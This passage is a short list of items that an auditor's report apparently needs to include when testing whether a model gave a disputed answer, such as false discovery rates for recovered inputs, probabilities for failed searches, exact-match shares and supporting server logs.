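- for a recovered input, the false discovery rate under the same conditions, with the number of recoveries behind it and an upper limit if there were no errors
- for a failed search, the probability that an input exists under several starting assumptions, including one that favours the person who made the complaint
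- the share of exact matches next to any similarity score
- any server log or other record showing that the model actually gave the answer, or a statement that the auditor found none
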